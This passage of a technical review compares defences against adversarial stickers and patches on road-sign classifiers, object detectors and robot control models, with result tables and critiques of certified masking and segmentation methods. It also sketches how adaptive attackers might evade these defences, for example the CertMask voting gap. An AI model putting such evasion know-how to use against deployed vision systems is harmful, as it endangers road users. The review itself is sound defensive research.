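In the first row, the single correct mask gives a defence rate of 0.6778, exactly the oracle's figure, so the semi-blind defender seems to have recovered the attacker's digital mask by repeating the attack. If so, the experiment tested whether a defender can choose the right mask from a short list that contains it. An attacker who used different settings or moved the stickers might use a mask that is not on the list.

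Applying all six estimated masks in sequence gave a defence rate of 0.7000, compared with 0.3514 in parallel. The correct mask always affects the final image when the masks are applied in sequence, but in parallel it repairs only one of six copies, and the other five can outweigh it. Using all six in sequence also caused a classification drop of 0.1667, while the parallel version caused none.

Random masks, by contrast, need to be applied in parallel, each to its own copy of the image. Applying 100 of them in sequence repaints the whole sign many times, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 63 points when the blocks did not overlap. In parallel, each copy keeps six of its original blocks, and different copies keep different parts of the sign. The 100 copies took an average of 0.4 seconds per image with unoptimized code.

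### How much of the sign a defence can repaint

The random-mask experiments also varied the share of the image that each mask marked. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and 100 masks in parallel, the results were:

| Share of blocks marked | Defence rate | Classification drop | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1648 | 0 | 0.5824 |
| 50% | 0.3268 | 0 | 0.6634 |
| 62.5% | 0.4102 | 0.0017 | 0.7043 |
| 75% | 0.4701 | 0.2500 | 0.6101 |

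Increasing the number of blocks from 10 to 12 corrected another 6% of the attacked images but caused a quarter of the clean ones to be misclassified. Such a sudden loss so close to the best setting is a concern for a defence that has to work on other signs and cameras.

A mask's position matters as well as its size. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, blanked single squares of 9 by 9 pixels in clean 32 by 32 pixel images of German road signs. A square at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, while one over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. The centre holds the digits or symbol that distinguish one class from another, so signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

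Part of this loss of accuracy comes from the classifier's training. When Saxena and colleagues put a normally trained network inside a defence that tries many masks, its accuracy on patched signs was 72.8%, slightly below the 76.1% it reached with no defence. After they trained the network on masked signs, the same defence reached 80.9%. The LISA-CNN in Zhao and Stamm's study was not trained on masked signs, although inpainting a block should do less harm than blanking it. The German test used digital square patches, so it is weak evidence of how well either defence would handle real stickers.

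### How common attacks must be for the defence to help

Calculating PDA at p = 0.5 means assuming that half of all road signs carry adversarial stickers. The real share is presumably far smaller, so a defence that runs on every image would mostly process clean signs.

The formula for PDA gives the share of attacks at which a defence starts to pay. Without a defence, accuracy is (1 − p) · CA. Subtracting this from the PDA leaves the gain:

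gain = p · DR − (1 − p) · CD

The gain is zero when:

p = CD / (CD + DR)

Below this break-even share, the defence causes more errors than it corrects. Zhao and Stamm's figures give the following values:

| Defence | Defence rate | Classification drop | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks, 62.5% of blocks | 0.4102 | 0.0017 | 0.4% |
| Six estimated masks in sequence | 0.7000 | 0.1667 | 19% |
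| Random masks, 75% of blocks | 0.4701 | 0.2500 | 35% |
| Median filter | 0.3777 | 0.3333 | 47% |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and uses no mask. It corrects more than a third of the attacked images, but it helps overall only if nearly half of all signs are attacked.

The random-mask defence looks far better, but stickered signs may be too rare on ordinary roads to reach even its break-even share of 0.4%. If one sign in 1,000 carried stickers, an undefended classifier would make one error per 1,000 signs, and the defended one would make about 2.3. This calculation counts all errors equally, though. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary misreading, the break-even share would fall to about 0.04%.

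Ranked estimated masks and digital watermarking have a measured drop of zero, so their break-even share is also zero, though that share is only as reliable as the measurement.

### How far to trust the figures

The evidence on clean images is limited. Many of the reported drops are multiples of one sixth, such as 0.1667 and 0.3333, which suggests a test set of about six photographs, probably one of each sign. The drop of 0.0017 would then be one error in 600 trials, which fits 100 repetitions on the same six photographs. Repeating the trials averages out the effect of the random masks but doesn't test new signs or lighting.

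With no errors on six independent photographs, the true error rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. A drop that large would raise the break-even share of the random-mask defence from 0.4% to almost half. In the oracle case, the drop is zero by definition, because the defender knows which signs are clean and leaves them alone.

The results on stickered signs are more reliable. With 90 photographs, a defence rate of 0.41 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and somewhat more in practice because all 90 show the same six signs. The gap between the oracle and random masks is too large to be due to chance, at least for these signs.

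However, the random-mask result is probably optimistic, because Zhao and Stamm tried several block sizes and shares, then reported the combination with the highest PDA on the same photographs. A defender who knew nothing about the attack could not have tuned the settings this way. Testing the chosen settings on separate photographs would have shown how much the 0.7043 depends on this tuning.

All the photographs show the signs from the front. An estimated mask describes positions on the sign, so on a road the defender would first have to find the sign and correct for the viewing angle. Any error would move the mask off the stickers. The study covers one attack on one small classifier and reports no adaptive attack.

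### Other work on the same problem

In 2019, Raju and Lipasti published a defence designed for this attack, although Zhao and Stamm wrote that they knew of none. Raju and Lipasti trained the classifier to keep the output of its first layer smooth. For the target label that suited the attacker best, this cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 17.5%, and an adaptive attack raised it only to 20%. Accuracy on ordinary test signs fell from 91% to 85.6%.

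Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, retrained a classifier of the same design on images with adversarial rectangles. The retrained classifier correctly labelled over 90% of stickered stop signs and all the clean ones.

Neither method needs a mask, and both sets of results look better than Zhao and Stamm's results without one. But both teams added the stickers digitally to 40 images of stop signs, and the 90 photographs are a harder and more realistic test. Nobody in these studies ran the retrained classifiers on the photographs, so we don't know how the methods compare on the same test.

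Later research has looked more at the number of patches than at plain stickers. Sharma and colleagues note that most defences assume a single patch, and that several salient regions make patches harder to locate. In their tests, four patches covering a total of 4% of the image reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy on Imagenette from 99% to 7%.

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) measured how the number of patches affects detection. They put one, two or four patches of optimised noise on ImageNet pictures and recorded how often each method correctly told attacked images from clean ones. The figures below cover attacks that fooled the classifier.

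| Method | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |

Themis covers one suspicious region at a time and raises an alert if the model's output changes. When there are two patches, covering one leaves the other in place, so the model may still output the wrong label. This probably explains why Themis performs so much worse with two patches. NAPGuard, a detector trained to recognise patches as objects, performs better with two because it needs to find only one of them.

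SpaNN takes the output of an early network layer, marks the strongest responses at each of 20 thresholds, and groups neighbouring marks into clusters. A small network then classifies the image as attacked or clean from how the number and shape of the clusters change with the threshold. Byrd Victorica and colleagues leave locating and removing the patches to future work. The early-layer spikes that Raju and Lipasti found suggest that the method might also respond to plain stickers, but this test used noisy patches.

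*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) trains an inpainting system on pairs of clean and contaminated signs, so the sign classifier needs no retraining. It targets patches of light, which, unlike stickers, brighten the sign without hiding what is printed on it.

Attackers have continued to develop plain stickers. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes black or white stickers, used singly or in pairs, that go in the same position on every street sign. A defender who could reproduce this attack would need only one mask for each sticker design, instead of one for each pair of signs. Masks computed from knowledge of only the older attack would cover the wrong places.

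## From 2020: defending without finding the sticker

From 2020, several groups treated locating the patch as the least reliable step and designed defences meant to give the right output wherever the patch lies. Most of these are certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output on a given image, even if the attacker knows the defence in full. This was a large advantage over digital watermarking and Local Gradients Smoothing, which had failed against adaptive attacks. Chiang and colleagues ran those attacks and proposed the first certified defence against patches in the same paper.

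### Limiting how many features a patch can reach

A classifier such as ResNet-50 turns an image into a grid of features and averages them to reach a label. Each feature depends on one region of the image, called its receptive field. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) argue that small patches work against this design for two reasons. ResNet-50's receptive fields measure 483 by 483 pixels, larger than a whole 224 by 224 image, so even a small patch reaches most of the features. Patches also tend to produce a few extreme feature values, which can dominate the average. In their test, patches covering 3% of the image made ResNet-50 mislabel 99.9% of ImageNet pictures.

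PatchGuard therefore uses a network with small receptive fields, for example 17 by 17 pixels. If neighbouring fields start 8 pixels apart, a 224 by 224 pixel image has 26 × 26 = 676 features, and a 32 by 32 pixel patch can reach at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them, about 5%. To change the label with so few features, the attacker has to give them abnormally large values. PatchGuard looks for such values and leaves them out of the total. If the attacker keeps the values modest, PatchGuard does not remove them, but the other 95% of the features should outweigh the patch.

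PatchGuard still searches for the patch's effects, but in the grid of features rather than in the image, and removing a few harmless features rarely changes the label. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, because features that depend on such small regions carry less information about whole objects. On ImageNet, PatchGuard labels only about 55% of clean images correctly, while the best undefended classifiers reach 80% to 90%.

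### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) works with any classifier. The defender prepares a fixed set of square masks, large enough and close enough together that at least one covers a patch of the allowed size wherever it lies. The masks are the same for every image, so they are not estimates of the patch's position.

Let n be the width of the image, p the width of the largest allowed patch, and k the number of mask positions along each side. The step s between masks and the mask width m are:

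s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. In each direction, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at any pixel from 0 to 32 fits inside the first mask, one that starts at pixel 33 fits inside the second, and so on. This gives a 6 by 6 grid of 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

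PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. Blank out the area under each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, find the majority label and list every mask that gave a different one.
3. Keep one of these dissenting masks in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 results match the dissenting label, output it. If not, discard it and try the next dissenting mask.
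4. If no dissenting label survives, output the majority label.

A majority vote in the first round cannot reliably determine the correct label, because most masks miss the patch and the attacker controls those results. Suppose a patch makes a classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 45", and that mask A covers the whole patch while mask B covers only part of it.

| First mask | Label after the first mask | Labels after adding a second mask | Result |
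|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | "Stop" all 36 times | Output "stop" |
| B | Yield | Mostly "yield", but "stop" when the second mask is A | Discard "yield" |
| The other 34 | Speed limit 45 | No second round for the majority label | None |

In this example the defence runs the classifier at most 36 + 2 × 36 = 108 times. On most clean images, all the first-round labels agree, so 36 runs are enough.

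### The condition for a certificate

The proof rests on the equation for an attacked image, I = (1 − M) · S + M · P. If a mask A covers every pixel where M is 1, then:

(1 − A) · I = (1 − A) · S

The masked copy of the attacked image is therefore identical to the masked copy of the clean scene, whatever the attacker printed. This means that the defender can check the clean image alone. If f is the classifier and y the true label, the condition is:

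f((1 − A) · (1 − B) · S) = y for every A and B in the mask set

A and B can be the same mask, so the 6 by 6 grid gives 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. The classifier has to label all 666 masked copies correctly.

If it does, no patch of the allowed size can cause a wrong output. There are only three ways a wrong label could come out:

- All the first-round labels agree on a wrong label. This cannot happen, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one.
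- A wrong dissenting label survives the second round. This cannot happen either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the right label.
- The defence falls back on a wrong majority label. In that case the right label was a dissenting one. The mask that covers the patch would have given it with every second mask, so the defence would already have output it.

The check needs the clean image and its true label, so it only works on a labelled test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass, and it estimates how well the defence would do against the worst possible patch. It is not a guarantee for any particular image from the road. It is also stricter than the accuracy reported in benchmarks of uncertified defences, which holds only for the patches tested.

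### Accuracy, patch size and running time

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with several networks. The best results came from a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the image into blocks and compares them with one another. They enlarged the pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Test images | Patch size | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified |
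|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| Imagenette | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The undefended ViT scored 84.8% on ImageNet, so PatchCleanser lowers accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. Another version of PatchGuard did better on CIFAR-10, with a certified accuracy of 57.7%. The first certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues, needed too much computation to run on ImageNet.

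Certified accuracy is much higher on Imagenette, which has ten very different classes, than on ImageNet. Road signs may be harder than either. In the test by Saxena and colleagues, blank squares over the centre of signs caused many errors. Those squares covered 8% of the picture, about the same share as one PatchCleanser mask, and an image fails the check if any single mask causes an error.

Larger patches need larger masks. With 36 masks, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112. Overestimating the patch size gradually lowers certified accuracy and hardly changes clean accuracy, but the proof no longer applies if the defender underestimates it.

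With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. Using fewer masks cut PatchCleanser's time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

### Why several stickers raise the cost

If there are two stickers, one mask may remove only one of them. The defender then has to use pairs of masks in the first round and add a second pair in the second round, so the certificate depends on images with up to four masks. In general, K stickers need K masks in the first round and up to 2K for the certificate. On the 6 by 6 grid, the numbers of masked copies are:

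| Separate stickers | Copies in the first round | Copies to check for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 630 | 66,675 |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,390,829 |
| 4 | 58,905 | 40,991,709 |

At the speed of the one-patch test, the first round for four stickers would take about 18 minutes per image, though parallel processing would shorten this. The classifier would also have to be right every time, even though eight masks could hide 65% of the image if each sticker could cover 2% of it.

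Two stickers already cause a large loss of accuracy. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. On Imagenette, the figure fell from 95.6% to 89.2%.

A defender could treat a group of stickers as one large patch and cover them all with a single mask. If the stickers are spread across a stop sign, like those of Eykholt and colleagues, the mask would also hide most of the sign.

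The sticker's shape matters too. A strip 5 pixels high across the whole image covers only about 2% of it, but no 64 by 64 mask can contain the strip. To allow for any rectangle that covers at most 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49.8% with this approach, compared with 68.2% for square patches of the same area.

### CertMask: one round instead of two

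*CertMask*, published in November 2025, drops the second round. It places its masks so that at least k of them cover the patch wherever it lies, with k = 6 in the main tests. The classifier labels each masked copy once. If all the labels agree, the defence outputs that label. If they differ and one label occurs exactly k times, the defence outputs that label, assuming it comes from the k copies in which a mask hides the patch. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

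For a ViT and a 2% patch, the paper reports certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet and 99.0% on Imagenette, compared with 62.1% and 96.4% for PatchCleanser. Clean accuracy on ImageNet is 84.5%.

These numbers probably do not measure the same guarantee. The paper proves how many masks are needed to cover every patch position k times, but not that the voting rule then returns the right label. If the six copies without the patch are all classified correctly, an attacker might design the patch so that a seventh copy is too. No label would then occur exactly six times, and the defence would output the wrong majority label.

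One round of masks can support the weaker guarantee that a successful attack always causes a disagreement and so raises an alert. Xiang and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, called Minority Reports, and certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against 2% patches. CertMask's 75.5% is similar, so it may be closer to a certified detection rate than a certified recovery rate.

The claimed time saving also depends on the number of masks. CertMask's running time grows in proportion to that number, while PatchCleanser's worst-case time grows with its square. But CertMask needs more masks because its masks are smaller. For a 32-pixel patch, 48-pixel masks and k = 6, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser, with 36 masks, classifies at most 666 different masked copies of the image.

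### MRCert: images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image, but in deployment it is unknown whether the input is clean. Running the same check on the input, with the label predicted without a mask in place of the true one, doesn't help. If a patch has changed the label of an image that would have passed the check when clean, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label. That label differs from the one predicted without a mask, so the attacked image always fails the check.

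*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) uses extra masks to tell the two kinds of input apart. If no pair of masks changes the label, it outputs the unmasked label. If some pair does, it looks for a single mask that keeps the label the same when any two more masks are added, and outputs the label under that mask. If there is no such mask, it treats the image as having two or more patches and makes a best attempt without a certificate.

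To certify the output, MRCert adds one more mask to whichever test the image passed. Passing this stricter test proves that no other patch of the allowed size could change the output. The clean original differs from the attacked image only inside one patch, so restoring the original pixels is equivalent to applying another patch. The defence must therefore give the clean image the same label.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser. They attacked 500 ImageNet images with digital patches and also ran the usual check on clean images.

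| ImageNet result | MRCert, 16-pixel patch | PatchCURE, 16-pixel patch | MRCert, 32-pixel patch | PatchCURE, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched images, correct label | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Successful attacks, correct label with a certificate | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Clean images, correct label | 81.3% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Clean images, correct label with a certificate | 57.8% | 63.5% | 39.5% | 53.4% |

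MRCert can certify some attacked images, which PatchCURE can never do, but it restores the correct label less often. This lower recovery rate might be acceptable in a vehicle that can slow down whenever a certificate is missing.

The certificate holds only if the image contains at most one patch. It guarantees the label the clean image would have received, which may be wrong. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

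### What the proofs assume

All of these defences need a limit on the size, shape and number of patches. The size limit is a share of the image, so the physical sticker size it corresponds to depends on the crop. If a stop sign 75 cm wide fills the picture, a 2% patch is a square with sides of about 11 cm. A sticker may also cast a shadow or blur into the pixels around it, and the limit has to include those pixels. Segment and Complete, a defence that does outline the patch, also has a guarantee, but only if its first outline is accurate enough.

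Distributed patches outside these limits have defeated such defences, as the DorPatch attack did in 2024.

### Patterns that cover a whole garment

An adversarial texture can cover all of a person's clothes. Certified masking is of little use against it because any mask that hid the texture would also hide most of the person. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) combine a rough masking step, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), with a detector that can tolerate what the mask misses.

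ASD converts the image to greyscale and applies a wavelet transform, which measures local contrast at several scales. At the finest scale, it takes each block of 2 by 2 pixels, with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and computes:

- horizontal difference: (b + d − a − c) / 2
- vertical difference: (c + d − a − b) / 2
- diagonal difference: (a + d − b − c) / 2

The strength of the pattern in that block is the square root of the sum of the three squares. ASD averages the strengths over neighbouring blocks and marks every place where the average exceeds 0.17. It repeats this on half-size and quarter-size versions of the image, adjusting the threshold for scale, and then blurs the marked areas.

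The chessboard patch from the Local Gradients Smoothing example, with brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8, has a diagonal difference of 0.6, which would be well above the threshold. Inside the flat black rectangle, all three differences are 0, so ASD would mark the rectangle's edges at most. Blurring those edges would leave most of the black area in place.

The detector processes four copies of the image, one untouched and three with masks based on one, two or three scales. ASD then merges the resulting boxes. If a mask erases a person from one copy, the detector can still find that person in another.

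An attacker can also keep the contrast below the threshold, so Zhang and colleagues pair ASD with a detector that other researchers had trained on images with faint adversarial changes. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet differences at scale i cannot exceed 2ⁱ · ε. They conclude from this that a pattern with small differences must change the pixels only slightly, but that is the converse of what they proved. The flat black rectangle has no differences inside it and still changes every pixel by 0.6.

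The combination did well in tests with attackers who knew the defence. One attack limited a patch to a narrow band of grey so that ASD would not mark it. This reduced average precision (AP) to 58.8% with an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector, compared with 92.7% with the specially trained one. The next table gives the AP of the specially trained detector, alone and with three defences, under the strongest adaptive attack that the researchers found for each. AdvPatch is a flat patch, AdvTshirt a larger patch on a shirt, AdvTexture a repeating pattern over all the clothes, and AdvCaT a pattern in four camouflage colours.

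| Defence | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector alone | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| With Local Gradients Smoothing | 95.0% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| With NAPGuard | 96.1% | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| With ASD | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

NAPGuard, which detects patches as objects, is nearly as good as ASD on AdvPatch but gives no benefit on AdvTexture. ASD's weakest result is on AdvCaT, whose limited colours also limit its contrast. AP on AdvCaT was only 31.8% with FCOS, another detector. The patches in these tests were digital, and the clothes were 3D renderings. None of the attacks used plain black and white stickers, which would test the gap in the argument more directly.

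### Suppressing the effect inside a robot's control model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) leave the image unchanged and try to cancel the patch's effect inside such a model.

They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, on runs without patches. Then they switch a patch on and off during ten runs and pick the feature whose strength follows it most consistently. A second component, called a probe, estimates from an earlier layer whether a patch is in view. Whenever the probe detects one, the defence changes the activity h at each position in the chosen layer:

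new h = h − λ · z · d

Here z is the strength of the chosen feature, d is its direction in the model's internal activity, and λ sets how much of the feature to remove. Both z and the probe's estimate come from an average over all parts of the image and all words of the instruction, so this defence indicates when a patch is present but not where it is.

Horiba and colleagues tested two models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, with 500 runs per setting. The patch appeared either three or ten times per run, for ten frames each time, or stayed in view throughout. These are the shares of runs in which the larger model, π0.5, completed its task:

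| Defence | No patch | 3 appearances | 10 appearances | Always in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 46.8% | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| Suppression when the probe detects a patch | 54.6% | 49.2% | 32.4% | 9.0% |
| Constant suppression | 35.2% | 9.4% | 16.2% | 7.4% |

With 500 runs per setting, the gain of 2.4 points for three appearances could easily be due to chance, while the gain of 6.4 points for ten appearances is probably real. The smaller model, SmolVLA, gained about one point in each of these settings and lost nearly five when there was no patch.

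The last column is the most relevant to a printed sticker, because a sticker fixed to an object in the workspace may stay in view for the whole task. The defence did not help in that case. Success was even lower, at 7.4%, when the researchers supplied the patch's true timing, so the probe wasn't the cause.

The probe may also miss other kinds of sticker. After training on the adversarial patch, it detected every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 5.7% of frames with a white patch and 2.2% with a black one. The plain patches were not attacks, so this result doesn't show that the probe would miss a plain sticker that worked as an attack. The researchers did not test the defence on a physical robot.

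### What a user loses without a location

PatchCleanser can also give a rough location for the patch. When its second round of masking confirms a minority label, the first-round mask that produced that label probably covers the patch. The location is imprecise because a 64-pixel mask has four times the area of a 32-pixel patch. The second round can also confirm a label when the mask covers only enough of the patch to disable it, so PatchCleanser's guarantee does not extend to the location.

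ASD marks areas of high contrast whether or not they are adversarial. Zhang and colleagues accept that it will blur some ordinary shirt patterns, since a detector rarely needs those patterns to find a person. The mask is therefore little help in identifying which shirts carry an attack.

PatchCleanser corrects the sign classifier's label but does not repair the image, so its output is useful only for sign classification. The vehicle's pedestrian detector and a human reviewer still receive an image with the sticker in it. If a defence locates the sticker and repairs the image, the vehicle can pass the repaired image to the classifier, the detector and the reviewer.

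Knowing where the sticker is also helps people respond to an attack. A road authority can send someone to remove a sticker from a particular sign, and a robot's operator can cover the affected object or move the camera. Researchers can't diagnose failures by comparing estimated and oracle masks if the defense doesn't estimate a mask.

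## From 2021: training a network to outline the sticker

Certified masking does not require locating the sticker. From 2021, other groups returned to locating it. They trained a network to learn what example patches have in common, whereas earlier defences had relied on hand-written rules such as "patches have sharp texture".

### Where the training masks come from

The networks perform segmentation, meaning they label every pixel, in this case as "patch" or "not patch". Training requires images with known masks, which in most fields people have to draw by hand. Here the experimenter chooses a mask M, pastes a patch there and keeps M as the correct answer. Every training image therefore has an oracle mask, but the finished defence has to work without one.

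In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) used this method to protect object detectors. For each of two datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead images), they produced 55,000 images by attacking Faster R-CNN with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They then trained a segmentation network, U-Net, on 50,000 of those images and used the rest to check its progress.

For each pixel, the network outputs a probability q that the pixel belongs to the patch. Training reduces the following loss, summed over all pixels:

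L = −Σ [M · log q + (1 − M) · log(1 − q)]

At a patch pixel, only the first term contributes to the loss. An output of q = 0.9 adds 0.11 and q = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The estimated mask R marks every pixel where q is above 0.5.

Small patches make this kind of training harder. In Chen and Wei's road-sign images, the patch usually covered less than 3% of the picture, so a network that marked nothing would label more than 97% of the pixels correctly. They found that an unweighted loss tended to produce masks that were all black or all white, so they weighted errors inside and outside the patch differently.

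### Attacking the network during training

A segmentation network is itself open to attack. Someone who knows the defence can design a patch that fools the object detector and also escapes the mask. Liu and colleagues prepared their network for this with "self-adversarial training":

1. Take a clean image and choose a position for a square patch.
2. Adjust the patch's pixels in 200 small steps to make the segmentation loss as large as possible.
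3. Train the network to outline this patch, using the known mask. Clean images make up 30% of the weight in the loss, so that the network also learns to leave them alone.

These steps do not use the object detector, which saves computation, lets the same network protect other detectors, and means that the training patches do not have to be harmful. The network learns to mark anything that looks like a patch, so it might also mark a harmless poster.

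*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trained against patches that attack the segmentation network and the classifier together. The 0.5 threshold makes such patches hard to design, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the mask unchanged and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The usual workaround is to apply the real threshold when computing the output and replace it with a smooth curve when computing gradients.

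An untrained segmentation network also gives misleading gradients, so Xu and colleagues split the training into two stages. In the first, the patches attack only the classifier. Once the segmentation network can find those patches, the second stage generates new ones at every training step to attack both the classifier and the segmentation network. PatchZero then fills the marked region with the dataset's average colour.

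### Completing the square

Even after this training, the network may find only part of a patch. Segment and Complete therefore adds a step called shape completion, which assumes the patch is a square of known size.

Let s be the side of the patch in pixels, and let Q be any s by s square in the image. The distance d(R, Q) is the number of pixels at which the estimated mask and the square differ. If R marks |R| pixels in total and k of them lie inside Q, then s² − k pixels of the square are unmarked and |R| − k marked pixels lie outside it. Adding these gives:

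d(R, Q) = s² + |R| − 2k

The completed mask covers every square for which:

d(R, Q) / s² ≤ γ

γ is the largest distance allowed, as a share of the patch's area. The true patch is one of the possible squares, so if the estimated mask is within γ of the true one, the completed mask must contain the whole patch.

Take a 5 by 5 image with a 3 by 3 patch in the middle, of which the network found seven pixels:

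| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Row 2 | – | found | found | missed | – |
| Row 3 | – | found | found | found | – |
| Row 4 | – | found | found | missed | – |
| Row 5 | – | – | – | – | – |

With s = 3 and |R| = 7, the distance is 16 − 2k. A 3 by 3 square fits into this image in nine positions:

| Position of the square | Marked pixels inside (k) | Distance | Distance / 9 |
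|---|---|---|---|
| On the patch | 7 | 2 | 0.22 |
| One pixel left | 6 | 4 | 0.44 |
| One pixel up, or one down | 5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| One pixel right | 4 | 8 | 0.89 |
| One left and one up, or one left and one down | 4 | 8 | 0.89 |
| One right and one up, or one right and one down | 3 | 10 | 1.11 |

The result depends heavily on γ. Below 0.22, no square qualifies, so the mask is empty. At 0.5, the mask also includes the square one pixel to the left and covers 12 pixels, three of them ordinary. At 0.9, it covers 23 of the 25 pixels.

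Liu and colleagues therefore start with a small γ and raise it until some square qualifies. At step t the value is:

γ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7^(t − 1)

The first three values are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.56. In the example, the search finds nothing at 0.10 and stops at 0.37, where the mask covers exactly the nine pixels of the patch. If nothing qualifies after 15 steps, the defence treats the image as having no patch. The value must stay below 1, because at 1 every square would qualify even if the network had marked nothing.

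### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the sticker appears in the image as an upright square whose size is on the defender's list. For COCO, the list was 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. The guarantee doesn't cover a square sticker seen at an angle, because it is no longer square in the image.

It also requires the estimated mask to be close enough to the true one, which the defender cannot check without knowing the true mask. This condition depends on what the network marks in the attacked image, which the attacker can influence, whereas PatchCleanser's condition depends only on the clean image.

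The search over γ weakens the guarantee further, because the guarantee applies only if the search does not stop too early. Suppose the patch is 100 by 100 pixels and the network marks only a 75 by 75 block in its middle. That block exactly matches another size on the list, so the search stops at its first value, 0.10. The completed mask is slightly larger than the block and leaves about a third of the patch uncovered. A fixed γ of 0.5 would have covered the whole patch, since the block's distance to the true patch is only 0.44.

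When the sticker's shape is unknown, Liu and colleagues combine the completed mask with the network's original mask. Their defence worked well on rectangles, circles and ellipses, although they trained it only on squares.

### How much each step contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images from each dataset, with patches in random positions. The table gives the detector's mAP under an adaptive attack with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

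| Defence | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| Network trained on ready-made patches | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| With self-adversarial training | 40.5% | 15.4% |
| With shape completion as well | 44.0% | 22.1% |
| No attack and no defence | 49.0% | 27.2% |

On COCO, training on 50,000 ready-made examples gave little protection against an attacker who knew the defence, and about three quarters of the total gain came from self-adversarial training. On xView, shape completion contributed the most. The full defence did not lower mAP on clean images in either dataset. Local Gradients Smoothing reached only 15.9% on COCO under an adaptive attack designed against it.

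This comparison did not include an oracle mask, so it is unclear whether the COCO score stayed five points below the clean one because the network missed some of the sticker's pixels or because the sticker covered objects.

### The cost of a few missed pixels

Xu and colleagues did include an oracle mask. They tested PatchZero on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, and on RESISC-45, a set of satellite and aerial pictures, with patches covering 9%. One attack could change the patch's pixels without limit, as a printed sticker can. The other used a more refined search but could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the classifier's accuracies:

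| Defence | ImageNet, no limit | ImageNet, limit of 0.3 | RESISC-45, no limit | RESISC-45, limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Oracle mask | 81.4% | 81.3% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| PatchZero, ordinary attack | 75.6% | 76.8% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
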